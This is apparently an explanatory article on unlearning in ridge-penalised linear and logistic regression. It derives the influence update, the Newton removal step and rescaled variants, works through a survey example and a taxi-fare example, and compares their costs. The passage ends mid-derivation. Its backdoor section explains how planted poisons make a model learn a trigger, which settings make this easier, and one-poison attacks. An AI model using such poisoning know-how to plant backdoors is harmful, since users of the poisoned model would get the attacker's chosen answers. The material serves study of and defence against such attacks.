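# Influence-function unlearning in linear and logistic models, and backdoor poisons that survive it

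## What are unlearning, influence functions and backdoor poisoning?

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. The simplest method is to retrain the model without that data. For linear and logistic models, a formula can instead correct the weights in one step. The formula is based on the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation affects an estimate. The corrected model is usually close to the retrained one but not identical. How much the difference matters depends on why the data had to be removed. If someone planted the data to make the model misbehave in response to a trigger, which is called backdoor poisoning, a small remaining effect may be enough for the attack to keep working.

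### Fitting a linear or logistic model

A linear model computes a score for an input by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the products. If $x$ is the vector of features (such as the pixel brightnesses of an image) and $w$ is the vector of weights, the score is $w^\top x$. Linear regression uses the score as its prediction. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability for each of two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$.

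Fitting the model means finding weights that make a loss small. For one training point the loss is $\tfrac12(y-w^\top x)^2$ in linear regression and $\log(1+\exp(-y\,w^\top x))$ in logistic regression. The total adds these up over all $n$ points and then adds a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights:

$$L(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w;x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

This form adds the penalty once, regardless of the number of points $n$. Some papers multiply it by $n$, so the same $\lambda$ can mean quite different strengths from one paper to another.

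The gradient is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to the weights, and it is zero at the minimum. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes the curvature, which is how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. In linear regression, one training point adds $-(y-w^\top x)\,x$ to the gradient and $xx^\top$ to the Hessian. For logistic regression, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gives the corresponding terms as $-\sigma(-y\,w^\top x)\,y\,x$ and $\sigma(w^\top x)\,\sigma(-w^\top x)\,xx^\top$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. In both models, a point's gradient is a multiple of its feature vector, and its size depends on how badly the model fits the point. The curvature depends on the weights in logistic regression but not in linear regression, which is why a removal formula can be exact for linear regression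 but only approximate for logistic regression.

The ridge penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss's curvature in every direction. This makes the loss strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never drops below some positive number, so it has exactly one lowest point. Without the penalty, the loss may not have a unique lowest point. Linear regression with more features than training points has infinitely many equally good solutions. Logistic regression has no best solution when a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly, because scaling up the separating weights always lowers the loss further.

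If we remove some training points, the loss on the remaining ones still contains the penalty and still has one minimum. "The model without these points" is therefore a single vector of weights, which anyone with the data and the value of $\lambda$ can compute. This vector is the target for unlearning. A neural network has no such fixed target, since two training runs on the same data can end with different weights.

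### Removing data from a model

The forget set is the group of training points that the operator has decided, or been asked, to remove. The remaining points are the retained data, and the model fitted from scratch on them is the retrained model. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) uses the same setup, defining the original and retrained models as the minimisers of two sums that differ only in the forget set's terms.

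Unlearning is exact if its result matches the retrained model. When training involves chance, Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, define a match as equality of distribution, meaning that over many runs, unlearning and retraining must produce each output equally often. Retraining is exact by definition. Other exact methods organise the original training so that removing data later requires redoing only part of it. Approximate unlearning skips retraining and produces a model that may differ somewhat from the retrained one. Some approximate methods come with a statistical guarantee called certified removal, which limits how easily an observer could tell the two models apart.

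Operators have two main reasons to remove data from a trained model. The first is legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have an organisation erase their records, and, as Mercuri and colleagues point out, a model trained on those records retains information from them after the database entry has been deleted. The second is to repair the model after learning that some training points are wrong or that an attacker planted them. For erasure, the concern is what somebody could infer about a person from the updated weights, whereas removal after an attack has failed if the model still gives the attacker's answer, however close its weights are to the right ones.

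A logistic regression on a few thousand points retrains in moments, so approximating the retrained model saves little time. The approximation is more useful when there are millions of points or a steady stream of deletion requests. Linear models are also used in larger systems, because a common way to adapt a big neural network to a new task is to leave most of it unchanged and fit a logistic regression as its last layer.

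### Where influence functions come from

*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) traces the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral dissertation. Statisticians already had the jackknife, which estimates the uncertainty of a statistic by leaving out one observation at a time and recomputing. In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, Jaeckel (1972) observed that leaving an observation out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. He proposed lowering the weight only slightly and taking the limit. In one example, the estimate makes a sum of slopes equal to zero, as it does when minimising a loss. He differentiated this estimate with respect to one observation's weight and got that observation's slope divided by the average curvature, apart from a minus sign. This is the gradient divided by the Hessian, the core of the modern removal formulas,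 for a model with a single parameter. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated the influence curve as the first derivative of an estimator and used it to study how well estimators withstand bad data.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, applied the idea to individual data points. He showed that when a point is deleted entirely, an algebraic identity gives the new least-squares estimate from quantities already computed in the full fit, so no refitting is needed. How far the estimate moves depends on both how badly the model fits the point and how unusual the point's features are, so a large misfit alone is a poor guide. In employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the year with the largest error relative to its expected size was 1956, but deleting 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, moved the estimate furthest.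 Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, extended this work to logistic regression, whose fits he found extremely sensitive to outlying points. He built his measures from numbers that the fitting procedure already computes.

The derivative at full weight does not by itself give the effect of deleting a point. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, plotted the effect of gradually lowering a point's weight, for two points whose complete deletion would change the fit equally. A slight reduction hardly mattered for one point but mattered a good deal for the other. Extrapolating from the derivative to weight zero therefore means guessing the shape of that curve.

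Koh and Liang brought influence functions into mainstream machine learning in 2017, with a way to compute them that avoids forming and inverting the Hessian. They wanted to find which training points account for a given prediction. To check the method, they fitted a logistic regression to MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one test image, and retrained without each in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. In the same paper, they also used the derivative to design barely visible changes to training images that made a neural network misclassify test images. All this work, from Cook onwards, used the formula to predict what a deletion would do. Unlearning uses the prediction to change the weights of a model that is then put to use, so errors in the prediction stay in the model instead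 of just making a ranking of data points slightly wrong.

### Backdoors as weight on the trigger

A poison is a training point that an attacker has planted or altered. Poisons can have many purposes, but the most important for unlearning is to create a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) made the threat widely known in *BadNets*, where they built neural networks that performed normally on a user's training and validation data but misbehaved on inputs the attacker chose. The attacker usually adds the trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to some training inputs and labels them with the target class. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

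In a linear model, adding a backdoor's trigger pattern $v$ to an input $x$ changes the score from $w^\top x$ to $w^\top x+w^\top v$. The shift $w^\top v$ is the same for every input. If the model puts enough weight on the trigger's features, the shift outweighs the rest of the input, and the model predicts the class the attacker chose.

For linear regression with a ridge penalty, a little algebra gives the size of the shift. Suppose the trigger sits on features that are zero in all clean data, as the corner pixels of a handwritten digit nearly always are. Let $m$ poisons carry the trigger and the target label $y_t$, and let $\bar a$ be the average score that the poisons get from their other features. Setting the gradient to zero yields

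$$w^\top v=\frac{m\lVert v\rVert^2}{m\lVert v\rVert^2+\lambda}\,\bigl(y_t-\bar a\bigr).$$

The fraction is the part of the gap between $\bar a$ and the target label that the trigger closes. For a white patch of three by three pixels, $\lVert v\rVert^2=9$. With a strong unscaled penalty of $\lambda=1{,}000$, this trigger closes 57% of the gap if there are 150 poisons and 12% if there are 15. With a six-by-six patch and the same penalty, 15 poisons close 35%. With the small patch and a penalty of $\lambda=1$, they close 99%. Logistic regression has no such closed formula, but it behaves similarly, because the poisons' remaining errors increase the weight on the trigger and the penalty limits it. With no poisons, $m$ is zero and so is the shift. Under these assumptions, a model retrained without the poisons has no backdoor, so any shortcut can be judged against it.

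### What decides whether a model learns the backdoor

According to the algebra, the number of poisons, the size of the trigger and the strength of the penalty matter. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) varied all three in *Backdoor Learning Curves*. They trained logistic, ridge and support vector classifiers (the last is a related method with a different loss) to tell two classes apart. The pairs were sevens and ones from MNIST, and classes such as airplanes and frogs from two sets of photographs. Each pair had 1,500 training and 500 test images. On the digits, the trigger was a random patch in the lower right corner. The poisons made up 1%, 10% or 20% of the training data.

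The method raises the weight on the poisons' loss from 0 to 1 and measures how quickly the loss on triggered test images falls. The slope at weight 0 is a sum of influence function values, so an operator can estimate a model's vulnerability to a given trigger without training on poisoned data.

Models learned the backdoor faster when there were more poisons, larger triggers or a weaker penalty. Weakly penalised models learned it quickly even from a small share of poisons, while their loss on clean images hardly changed, so a check on clean data would not have revealed the problem. Strongly penalised models generally learned it slowly. Between these extremes, Cinà and colleagues found settings at which a classifier was still accurate on clean images and mostly ignored the trigger, though larger or more visible triggers left fewer such settings. In the linear models, the overall size of the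 weights grew as the models learned the backdoor, and in a poisoned digit classifier the large new weights were in the bottom right corner, where the patch was.

One sentence in the paper says the safe settings for linear classifiers are found among "low-regularized" models, which contradicts the paper's own curves and conclusion. This is probably a mix-up between $\lambda$ and its inverse $C$, which support vector software usually takes as input. The journal version, *Backdoor learning curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024), explains how the two are related. The algebra supports the reading that a stronger penalty protects against backdoors.

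Later theory mostly supports this picture, with some complications. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) adds the clean data to the list of factors and shows that, for a given size, the best trigger points in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. A blank corner is a good place for a patch because the clean images contain nothing there to counteract the trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) finds that a linear model's response depends on the share of poisons times the square of the trigger's strength, the same combination as $m\lVert v\rVert^2$ above. In one of its settings, the attack needs roughly ten times the share of poisons to succeed more than half the time on a linear model as it does on a feature-learning network.

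A stronger trigger does not always help the attacker, however. According to *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), in regularised linear models with many features, adding poisons increases the model's alignment with a weak trigger but can reduce it when the training trigger is strong. The formula above suggests that this can happen because a very bright patch needs only a small weight to fit the poisons' labels, and that weight has little effect on the model's output when a later patch is fainter.

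A model can be unsafe even when only a tiny share of its training data is poisoned. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one planted point can, with high probability, backdoor a linear regression, provided the attacker can choose the trigger's strength both in training and when the model is used. In the proof, the attacker never sees the clean data but knows the learning algorithm, the penalty, the number of training points and a bound on the size of those points, and can query the poisoned model.

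## How is the removal update built for linear and logistic models?

Let $w^*$ be the weights that minimise the loss over all $n$ training points, and let $w_R$ be the weights of the retrained model. Two one-step formulas estimate the change from $w^*$ to $w_R$. Both multiply the removed points' gradients by an inverse Hessian, and they differ only in the data used to compute the Hessian.

### The influence update

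Write $\ell_i(w)$ for the loss on training point $i$, and attach a multiplier $c_i$ to it:

$$L(w;c)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,\ell_i(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

With every multiplier at one, this is the original loss. With the multipliers of the forget set $F$ at zero, it is the loss on the retained data. Now lower the forget set's multipliers together from $1$ to $1-t$, and let $w(t)$ be the best weights at each stage. Then $w(0)=w^*$ and $w(1)=w_R$. At every stage the gradient is zero:

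$$\sum_{i\notin F}\nabla\ell_i(w(t))+(1-t)\sum_{j\in F}\nabla\ell_j(w(t))+\lambda\,w(t)=0 .$$

Differentiate this condition with respect to $t$. Every term depends on $w(t)$, and by the chain rule these dependences add up to $H_t\,w'(t)$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the reweighted loss. The factor $(1-t)$ also depends on $t$ directly, which adds minus the forget set's gradients. The result is

$$H_t\,w'(t)=\sum_{j\in F}\nabla\ell_j(w(t)).$$

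At $t=0$ the matrix $H_t$ is the Hessian $H$ of the loss on all the original data. Let $g_F$ be the sum of the removed points' gradients at $w^*$. The weights then start to move at the rate $H^{-1}g_F$, and the influence update assumes that they keep this rate until the multipliers reach zero:

$$w_{\text{inf}}=w^*+H^{-1}g_F .$$

The sign is positive because training moved the weights against these gradients to lower the loss on the removed points, and removal reverses that movement. The inverse Hessian determines how far the weights move. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal, which is low in directions where the data vary little. But $H$ also includes the removed points, and the influence update is inaccurate because their own curvature still counts as resistance to their removal.

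Koh and Liang's version looks different because they average the loss over the points instead of summing it. Removing a point then means changing its weight by $-1/n$. Their Hessian is also smaller by a factor of $n$, so the two factors cancel.

### The Newton removal step

Newton's method minimises a function by replacing it with a quadratic that has the same gradient and curvature at the current position, then jumping to the lowest point of the quadratic. Here the function is the retained-data loss $L_R$ and the starting position is $w^*$. For a small move $\Delta$,

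$$L_R(w^*+\Delta)\approx L_R(w^*)+\nabla L_R(w^*)^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H_R\,\Delta ,$$

where $H_R$ is the Hessian of the retained data, including the penalty. The lowest point of the right-hand side is at $\Delta=-H_R^{-1}\nabla L_R(w^*)$. Since the full gradient is zero at $w^*$, the retained data's gradient there must be $-g_F$. So the Newton removal step is

$$w_{\text{Newton}}=w^*+H_R^{-1}g_F,\qquad H_R=H-C_F ,$$

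where $C_F$ is the sum of the removed points' own Hessians.

Replacing the retained data's gradient with $-g_F$ lets the operator compute gradients only for the points being removed. This replacement is valid only if training reached the minimum. If the optimiser stopped early, a step built from $g_F$ does not correct the leftover gradient. The same happens after an earlier approximate removal, which leaves the weights slightly away from the minimum.

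*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the penalty by the number of points, giving $\tfrac{\lambda n}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. Removing $m$ points then removes part of the penalty too, so the update adds $m\lambda w^*$ to the removed gradients and uses $\lambda(n-m)$ in the retained Hessian. An operator who trained with this penalty but left out the extra gradient term would end up with a retained-data gradient of $-m\lambda w^*$ even in linear regression, where the step should be exact.

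### The formulas for the two models

For both models, the Hessian of a single point is a number $\varphi$ times $xx^\top$:

| | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of one point | $-(y-w^\top x)\,x$ | $-\sigma(-y\,w^\top x)\,y\,x$ |
| Hessian of one point | $xx^\top$, so $\varphi=1$ | $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$, so $\varphi=p(1-p)$ |

Here $p=\sigma(w^\top x)$ is the predicted probability of the positive class. The two Hessians are therefore

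$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi_i x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I,\qquad H_R=\sum_{i\notin F}\varphi_i x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I .$$

In logistic regression, $\varphi$ is largest, at one quarter, when the predicted probability is one half. It approaches zero as the probability nears zero or one, whether or not the prediction is right. A confidently misclassified point therefore has a large gradient but almost no curvature.

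The factors of two in these formulas are worth checking when copying them from papers. Guo and colleagues define the squared loss without the factor of one half but give its Hessian as $xx^\top$ instead of $2xx^\top$. Using this Hessian with the gradient of their loss would roughly double the step.

### Why the Newton removal step is exact for least squares

In linear regression, the retained-data loss is itself quadratic, so Newton's approximation is the loss and its lowest point is the retrained model. The same conclusion follows from the gradient residual, which is the gradient of the retained-data loss at the updated weights. The residual is zero only if the update has reached the retrained model. For a quadratic loss, a move $\Delta$ changes the gradient by exactly $H_R\Delta$, so the residual is $-g_F+H_R\Delta$. With $\Delta=H_R^{-1}g_F$ this is zero. With the influence update it is

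$$-g_F+H_RH^{-1}g_F=-C_F\,H^{-1}g_F ,$$

which is the removed points' curvature times the step just taken, with a minus sign. Unless the step is zero in every direction in which the removed points have curvature, some residual remains.

In logistic regression, the Newton removal step is inexact only because the curvature changes as the weights move. The influence update has this error and another from using the wrong Hessian.

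A model with a single constant feature, $x=1$, shows both errors. The operator fits it with $\lambda=1$ to twenty survey answers, ten "yes" and ten "no". The fitted weight is 0 by symmetry, so the predicted probability of "yes" is one half. The operator then removes five of the "no" answers. Each has a gradient of 0.5, so $g_F=2.5$. The full Hessian is $20\times0.25+1=6$, and the retained one is $15\times0.25+1=4.75$. The influence update uses the full Hessian and gives a weight of $2.5/6=0.417$. The Newton removal step uses the retained one and gives $2.5/4.75=0.526$, while retraining gives 0.536. The Newton step falls slightly short because it uses a fixed curvature of 0.25 per point, while the actual curvature drops to 0.233 at the retrained weight.

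### How far the influence update falls short for one point

When the operator removes a single point, the two updates point in the same direction, and one number gives the ratio of their lengths. This number is the point's leverage:

$$h=\varphi\,x^\top H^{-1}x .$$

Leverage is the share of the curvature that the point supplies in its own direction. The relation between the updates follows from the Sherman-Morrison identity, which gives the inverse of a matrix after subtracting a multiple of $xx^\top$:

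$$(H-\varphi xx^\top)^{-1}=H^{-1}+\frac{\varphi\,H^{-1}xx^\top H^{-1}}{1-\varphi\,x^\top H^{-1}x}.$$

The matrix on the left is $H_R^{-1}$, and the denominator on the right is $1-h$. The removed point's gradient $g$ is a multiple of $x$, so $\varphi H^{-1}xx^\top H^{-1}g=h\,H^{-1}g$. Multiplying both sides of the identity by $g$ gives

$$H_R^{-1}g=H^{-1}g+\frac{h}{1-h}H^{-1}g=\frac{H^{-1}g}{1-h}.$$

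The influence update is therefore only $1-h$ times the Newton removal step. In linear regression, the Newton step is the true change, so the influence update is exactly $1-h$ times the true change. But in logistic regression, the Newton step only approximates the true change.

Suppose a taxi firm predicts fares from distance using a model with one weight, the price per kilometre, and $\lambda=1$. Three trips of 1, 2 and 3 kilometres cost £3, £6 and £10, and a discounted trip of 5 kilometres cost £11. The Hessian is $1+4+9+25+1=40$, and the fitted price is £2.50 per kilometre. The passenger on the 5-kilometre trip asks the firm to delete the record. The model predicted £12.50 for this trip, £1.50 too much, so the trip's gradient is $1.5\times5=7.5$. The Hessian without this trip is 15.

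- The influence update adds $7.5/40=0.1875$, giving £2.69.
- The Newton removal step adds $7.5/15=0.5$, giving £3.00, which is what retraining gives.

The long trip's leverage is $25/40=0.625$, so the influence update makes 37.5% of the true change. The one-kilometre trip's leverage is $1/40$, so the update would make 97.5% of the change.

The shortfall comes from extrapolating from the derivative at full weight, a risk Cook pointed out in 1986. Lowering the long trip's multiplier from one to one half raises the price by 0.136, and lowering it from one half to zero raises the price by a further 0.364. As the multiplier falls, the trip contributes less curvature to hold the price down, so each further reduction has a larger effect.

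With a ridge penalty, a point's leverage is always below one, but it can come close if the point is far from the others. If the discounted trip had been a 50-kilometre airport run for £110, its leverage would be 99.4%. Retraining without it would raise the price per kilometre from £2.20 to £3.00, while the influence update would raise it by less than half a penny. Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2021) prove in *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* that, in linear regression, as a point's features and label grow together, the influence update for removing it shrinks to zero, while the change from retraining approaches a fixed, generally non-zero value.

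Most points in a large dataset have low leverage, because the leverages of all $n$ training points add up to less than the number of features $d$ and so average less than $d/n$. With ten features and 10,000 points, the average is below 0.1%, and the choice of Hessian hardly matters for a typical single deletion. It matters more when there are nearly as many features as points, or when several similar points are deleted together. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the identity for identical copies of a point. The copies' leverages add up, so a group of points with low individual leverage can have high combined leverage, which matters when the group is a set of poisons.

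### Rescaled influence functions

Since the shortfall for a single point is known, the operator can correct it. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, divide each point's influence by one minus its leverage and then add up the results:

$$w_{\text{RIF}}=w^*+\sum_{j\in F}\frac{H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j(w^*)}{1-h_j}.$$

Each term is the Newton removal step for deleting that point alone, so the method is exact when deleting a single point in linear regression. As with the influence update, the effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' effects, so an operator can compute these effects once and reuse them for any forget set.

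The correction is incomplete for groups because each term assumes that the other removed points are still in the data. In the survey example, each "no" answer has a leverage of $0.25/6=4.2\%$. Dividing by $1-0.042$ increases the total step only from 0.417 to 0.435, whereas accounting for the five answers' combined leverage of 20.8% would increase it to 0.526. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that rescaled influence functions stay close to the Newton removal step if the forget set is not too large and its points' gradients and curvatures overlap little. Random data with many features tend to meet this condition, but a group of points that share a strong feature may not.

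In their 2026 paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a second correction, which multiplies the whole step by $n/(n-k)$ when $k$ points are removed. If those points are a random sample, the curvature from the data shrinks to about $(n-k)/n$ of its original size, so the step should grow by the inverse factor. They call the result a doubly rescaled influence function. In the survey example it gives 0.580, which overshoots because the two corrections partly overlap in such a small dataset and the curvature from the penalty does not shrink when points are removed. The correction is meant for large datasets, where both effects are usually small.

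### The projective residual update

Izzo and colleagues' method avoids multiplying by a $d\times d$ matrix when a request arrives. For linear regression, it first works out what the retrained model would predict for each deleted point, without retraining. For a single point, this needs only the leverage $h$, because the retrained model's error on the point is the old error divided by $1-h$. The taxi firm's model overestimated the long trip by £1.50, and $1.50/0.375=4$, so the retrained model would overestimate it by £4 and predict £15. This matches the price of five kilometres at £3 per kilometre. For $k$ points, the operator solves a system of $k$ equations built from the hat matrix, $X(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$, where the rows of $X$ are the training points. The diagonal entries of this matrix are the leverages, and the other entries measure how much pairs of points overlap.

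The method then replaces each deleted point's label with this prediction, $\hat y_i$, and takes the gradient of the loss on the relabelled points. Since $\hat y_i=w_R^\top x_i$, the gradient at the old weights is

$$\sum_{i\in F}(w^{*\top}x_i-\hat y_i)\,x_i=A\,(w^*-w_R),\qquad A=\sum_{i\in F}x_ix_i^\top .$$

The retrained weights are on the right-hand side, although the operator never computed them. If $A$ had an inverse, multiplying by it would give the full change. With fewer deleted points than features it has none, so the method uses a pseudoinverse, which inverts $A$ only in the directions that the deleted points span. The result is

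$$w_{\text{PRU}}=w^*+P\,(w_R-w^*),$$

where $P$ projects onto the span of the deleted points' feature vectors. The updated model gives the same predictions as the retrained one on the deleted points, but it leaves out any part of the change outside their span. Izzo and colleagues prove that no method using only gradients at the deleted points' features can get closer to the retrained weights.

The projective residual update misses more of the true change when the features are strongly correlated. Removing a single point changes the retrained weights along $H^{-1}x$, but the update can move them only along $x$. These directions are nearly the same when the features are uncorrelated and equally spread. With strong correlation, retraining also adjusts the weights in directions that the projection cannot reach. By contrast, the influence update for a single point has the right direction but the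 wrong length.

For logistic regression, a Newton step solves a least-squares problem in which each point has weight $p(1-p)$ and an adjusted label. Izzo and colleagues apply their method to this problem, which gives the projection of the Newton removal step onto the span of the deleted points. Their update therefore also has the Newton step's approximation error.

### First-order and second-order updates

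Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2023), designed their updates to correct training points as well as delete them. An operator might want to blank out a telephone number in a set of emails, for example, or fix a wrong label. Let $\tilde g$ be the sum of the corrected points' gradients and $g$ the sum of the originals', both at the old weights. The two updates are

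$$\Delta_{\text{first}}=-\tau(\tilde g-g),\qquad \Delta_{\text{second}}=-H^{-1}(\tilde g-g).$$

Deletion adds no corrected points, so $\tilde g=0$. The second-order update is then the influence update, with the Hessian of all the original data. The first-order update becomes $\tau g_F$, a step that raises the loss on the forget set. It replaces the inverse Hessian with a single number $\tau$, the unlearning rate, which the operator must choose. In the survey example, the influence update corresponds to $\tau=1/6$ and the Newton removal step to $\tau=1/4.75$. With several features, usually no single $\tau$ can reproduce either update, because the inverse Hessian scales some directions more than others.

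The second-order update is more accurate for some corrections than for deletions. In linear regression the Hessian depends on the features but not on the labels, so correcting only labels leaves it unchanged, and the update gives exactly the weights that retraining on the corrected data would give. In the taxi example, correcting the long trip's fare from £11 to £15 adds $5\times4/40=0.5$ and gives the retrained price of £3.00. Deleting the trip with the same Hessian gave £2.69.

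### What each update costs

The running times below are for removing $k$ points from a model with $d$ weights. They assume the operator has already done all the preparation possible before a request arrives. The notation $O(d^2)$ means that the time grows at most in proportion to $d^2$.

| Method | Change to the old weights | Time per request | Survey example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (linear regression) | $w_R-w^*$ | $O(nd^2)$ | 0.536 |
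| Influence update | $H^{-1}g_F$ | $O(d^2)$ | 0.417 |
| Newton removal step | $H_R^{-1}g_F$ | $O(kd^2)$ to $O(nd^2)$ | 0.526 |
| Rescaled influence | $\sum_j H^{-1}g_j/(1-h_j)$ | $O(kd^2)$ | 0.435 |
| Projective residual update | projection of the Newton removal step | $O(k^2d)$ | 0.526 |
| First-order update | $\tau g_F$ | $O(kd)$ | $2.5\,\tau$ |

The survey example is a logistic regression, so the running time in the first row does not apply to it. Training a logistic regression by stochastic gradient descent takes $O(ndP)$ time for $P$ passes over the data. The projective residual update matches the Newton removal step in this example only because the model has a single feature, so the projection loses nothing.

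The influence update is fast because the operator can form and invert $H$ in advance and reuse the inverse for every request. Forming and inverting $H$ takes $O(nd^2+d^3)$ time and $O(d^2)$ memory. Once this is done, Warnecke and colleagues correct a linear model with about 2,000 weights in less than a second. If $H$ is too large to store, the operator can use Koh and Liang's methods, which avoid forming it. One finds $H^{-1}g$ by minimising $\tfrac12 t^\top Ht-g^\top t$ over $t$, which requires only products of $H$ with a vector. Each product takes $O(nd)$ time, and a good approximation usually needs far fewer than $d$ products.

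Papers give different running times for the Newton removal step because they assume different preparation. Guo and colleagues form the Hessian in advance and invert it after each request, which takes $O(d^3)$. Izzo and colleagues give $O(kd^2)$ for linear regression, where an extension of the Sherman-Morrison identity to $k$ points updates the stored inverse directly, and up to $O(nd^2)$ in general. The faster calculation also works for the first removal from a logistic model, because the Hessian of the retained data at the old weights differs from the full one only by the removed points' terms. But the update changes the weights and therefore every point's curvature, so the operator has to rebuild the Hessian before the next request. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, removing data from a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten threes from eights took 0.04 seconds, compared with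 15.6 seconds for training.

Rescaled influence functions need one extra product with $H^{-1}$ per removed point, to compute its leverage. An operator with enough memory can compute every point's rescaled influence in advance and store the results as $nd$ numbers. Removing $k$ points then only requires adding up $k$ vectors.

The projective residual update is fastest when there are many features and few deletions. Izzo and colleagues timed it on synthetic data with 3,000 features and 30,000 points. Removing one point took 0.03% of the time for retraining, compared with 0.28% for the influence update. For 50 points, the projective residual update was slower, at 0.59% compared with 0.33%. These times exclude preparation, which Izzo and colleagues put at about $O(nd^2)$ for all the methods. That seems too low for a method that stores the whole hat matrix, which has $n^2$ entries and takes $O(n^2d)$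 time to compute by ordinary multiplication. For a million training points, the matrix would have a trillion entries, so an operator would have to compute the relevant entries on request and would lose much of the speed.

### One name for two formulas

Papers name these updates inconsistently. Koh and Liang derive the formula with the full-data Hessian and describe it as taking "a single Newton step". This is accurate for the tiny change in a point's weight that they consider, but it is not the Newton step for deleting the point. Guo and colleagues use the retained-data Hessian and call the method a Newton update, but they also say, citing Koh and Liang, that the change it makes is known as the influence function. Izzo and colleagues distinguish the two, calling them the "influence method" and "Newton's method".

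The confusion affects *Hard to Forget* (2022), a paper on attacks against unlearning. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld set out to describe Guo and colleagues' algorithm, but the version they printed is the influence update. Their formula takes the Hessian on the initial training data, including the points to be erased, and their pseudocode computes the update before removing those points from the dataset.

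The difference matters because Guo and colleagues' method uses a running upper bound on the gradient residual to decide when to retrain, and Marchant and colleagues use the same bound. Guo and colleagues derived it for the retained-data Hessian, where the only error comes from curvature that changes during the step, so it omits the term $C_FH^{-1}g_F$ that the full-data Hessian adds. In linear regression the curvature never changes, so the bound is zero for any removal. This is correct for the Newton removal step. But if the taxi firm deleted the long trip with the full-data Hessian, the residual's size would be $25\times0.1875=4.69$, and the bound would still be zero.

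## How large is the error when nobody is attacking?

On ordinary data, the Newton removal step usually produces a model very close to the retrained one. The influence update falls short of the retrained model by an amount that depends mainly on the number of features per training point and how much data the operator removes. The evidence comes from experiments on real datasets and theorems about idealised ones.

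### Removing groups of similar points

In 2017, Koh and Liang checked influence estimates for one point at a time. In 2019, Koh and colleagues tested them on groups of points. They fitted logistic regressions to five datasets: hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and text about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points, and retrained the model without each group. Most of the groups consisted of similar points, such as those that shared a feature value or all strongly influenced the same test prediction. Random groups would have made an easy test, because the remaining data resemble the removed points.

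The influence estimates ranked the groups nearly correctly. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. But the predicted effects were usually too small, sometimes by a wide margin. The exception was groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test point, probably because the loss flattens out as a prediction improves, so a linear estimate overstates the drop.

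Influence estimates can rank changes well and still give inaccurate updates. If every estimate were half the true change, the ranking would be perfect, but every influence update would make only half the necessary change.

Koh and colleagues also computed the Newton removal step on four of the datasets. It matched the actual effects closely, with somewhat larger errors on the hospital data, so most of the influence estimates' error came from using the Hessian of all the original data, and little came from curvature changing as the weights move. They proved that influence estimates are too small in some special cases, such as removing several copies of one point, but constructed counterexamples for the general case. They did not explain why underestimation was so common in real data.

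### Image, text and audio features

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) answered much of that question. They ran a similar comparison on the first five tasks below, removing 0.1% to 5% of the training points, and used the film reviews for a separate test. They represented the emails by word counts and passed every other input through a neural network already trained on other data. The network's outputs served as fixed features for a logistic regression.

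| Task | Training points | Features | Features per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural or artificial sounds | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 |
| Cats or dogs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| Trucks or cars | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| Dogs or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 |
| Spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 40,000 | 512 | 0.013 |

Influence estimates were typically too small in all five tasks. Rescaled influence functions, which divide each point's influence by one minus its leverage, gave estimates close to the true values and to those from the Newton removal step. The rescaled estimates were less accurate on the sound data.

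Leverage explains both patterns that Koh and colleagues found. It is never negative, so ignoring it makes the estimates too small. If most points have similar leverage, all the estimates are too small by a similar factor and their order stays the same, but the order can change when leverages differ. In the cats and dogs data, the effects of groups that Rubinstein and Hopkins had selected in different ways were underestimated to such different degrees that a larger predicted effect sometimes went with a smaller actual one. An operator therefore cannot correct the influence update by multiplying every step by the same constant.

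### The number of points and the ridge penalty

The leverages of all the training points add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda},$$

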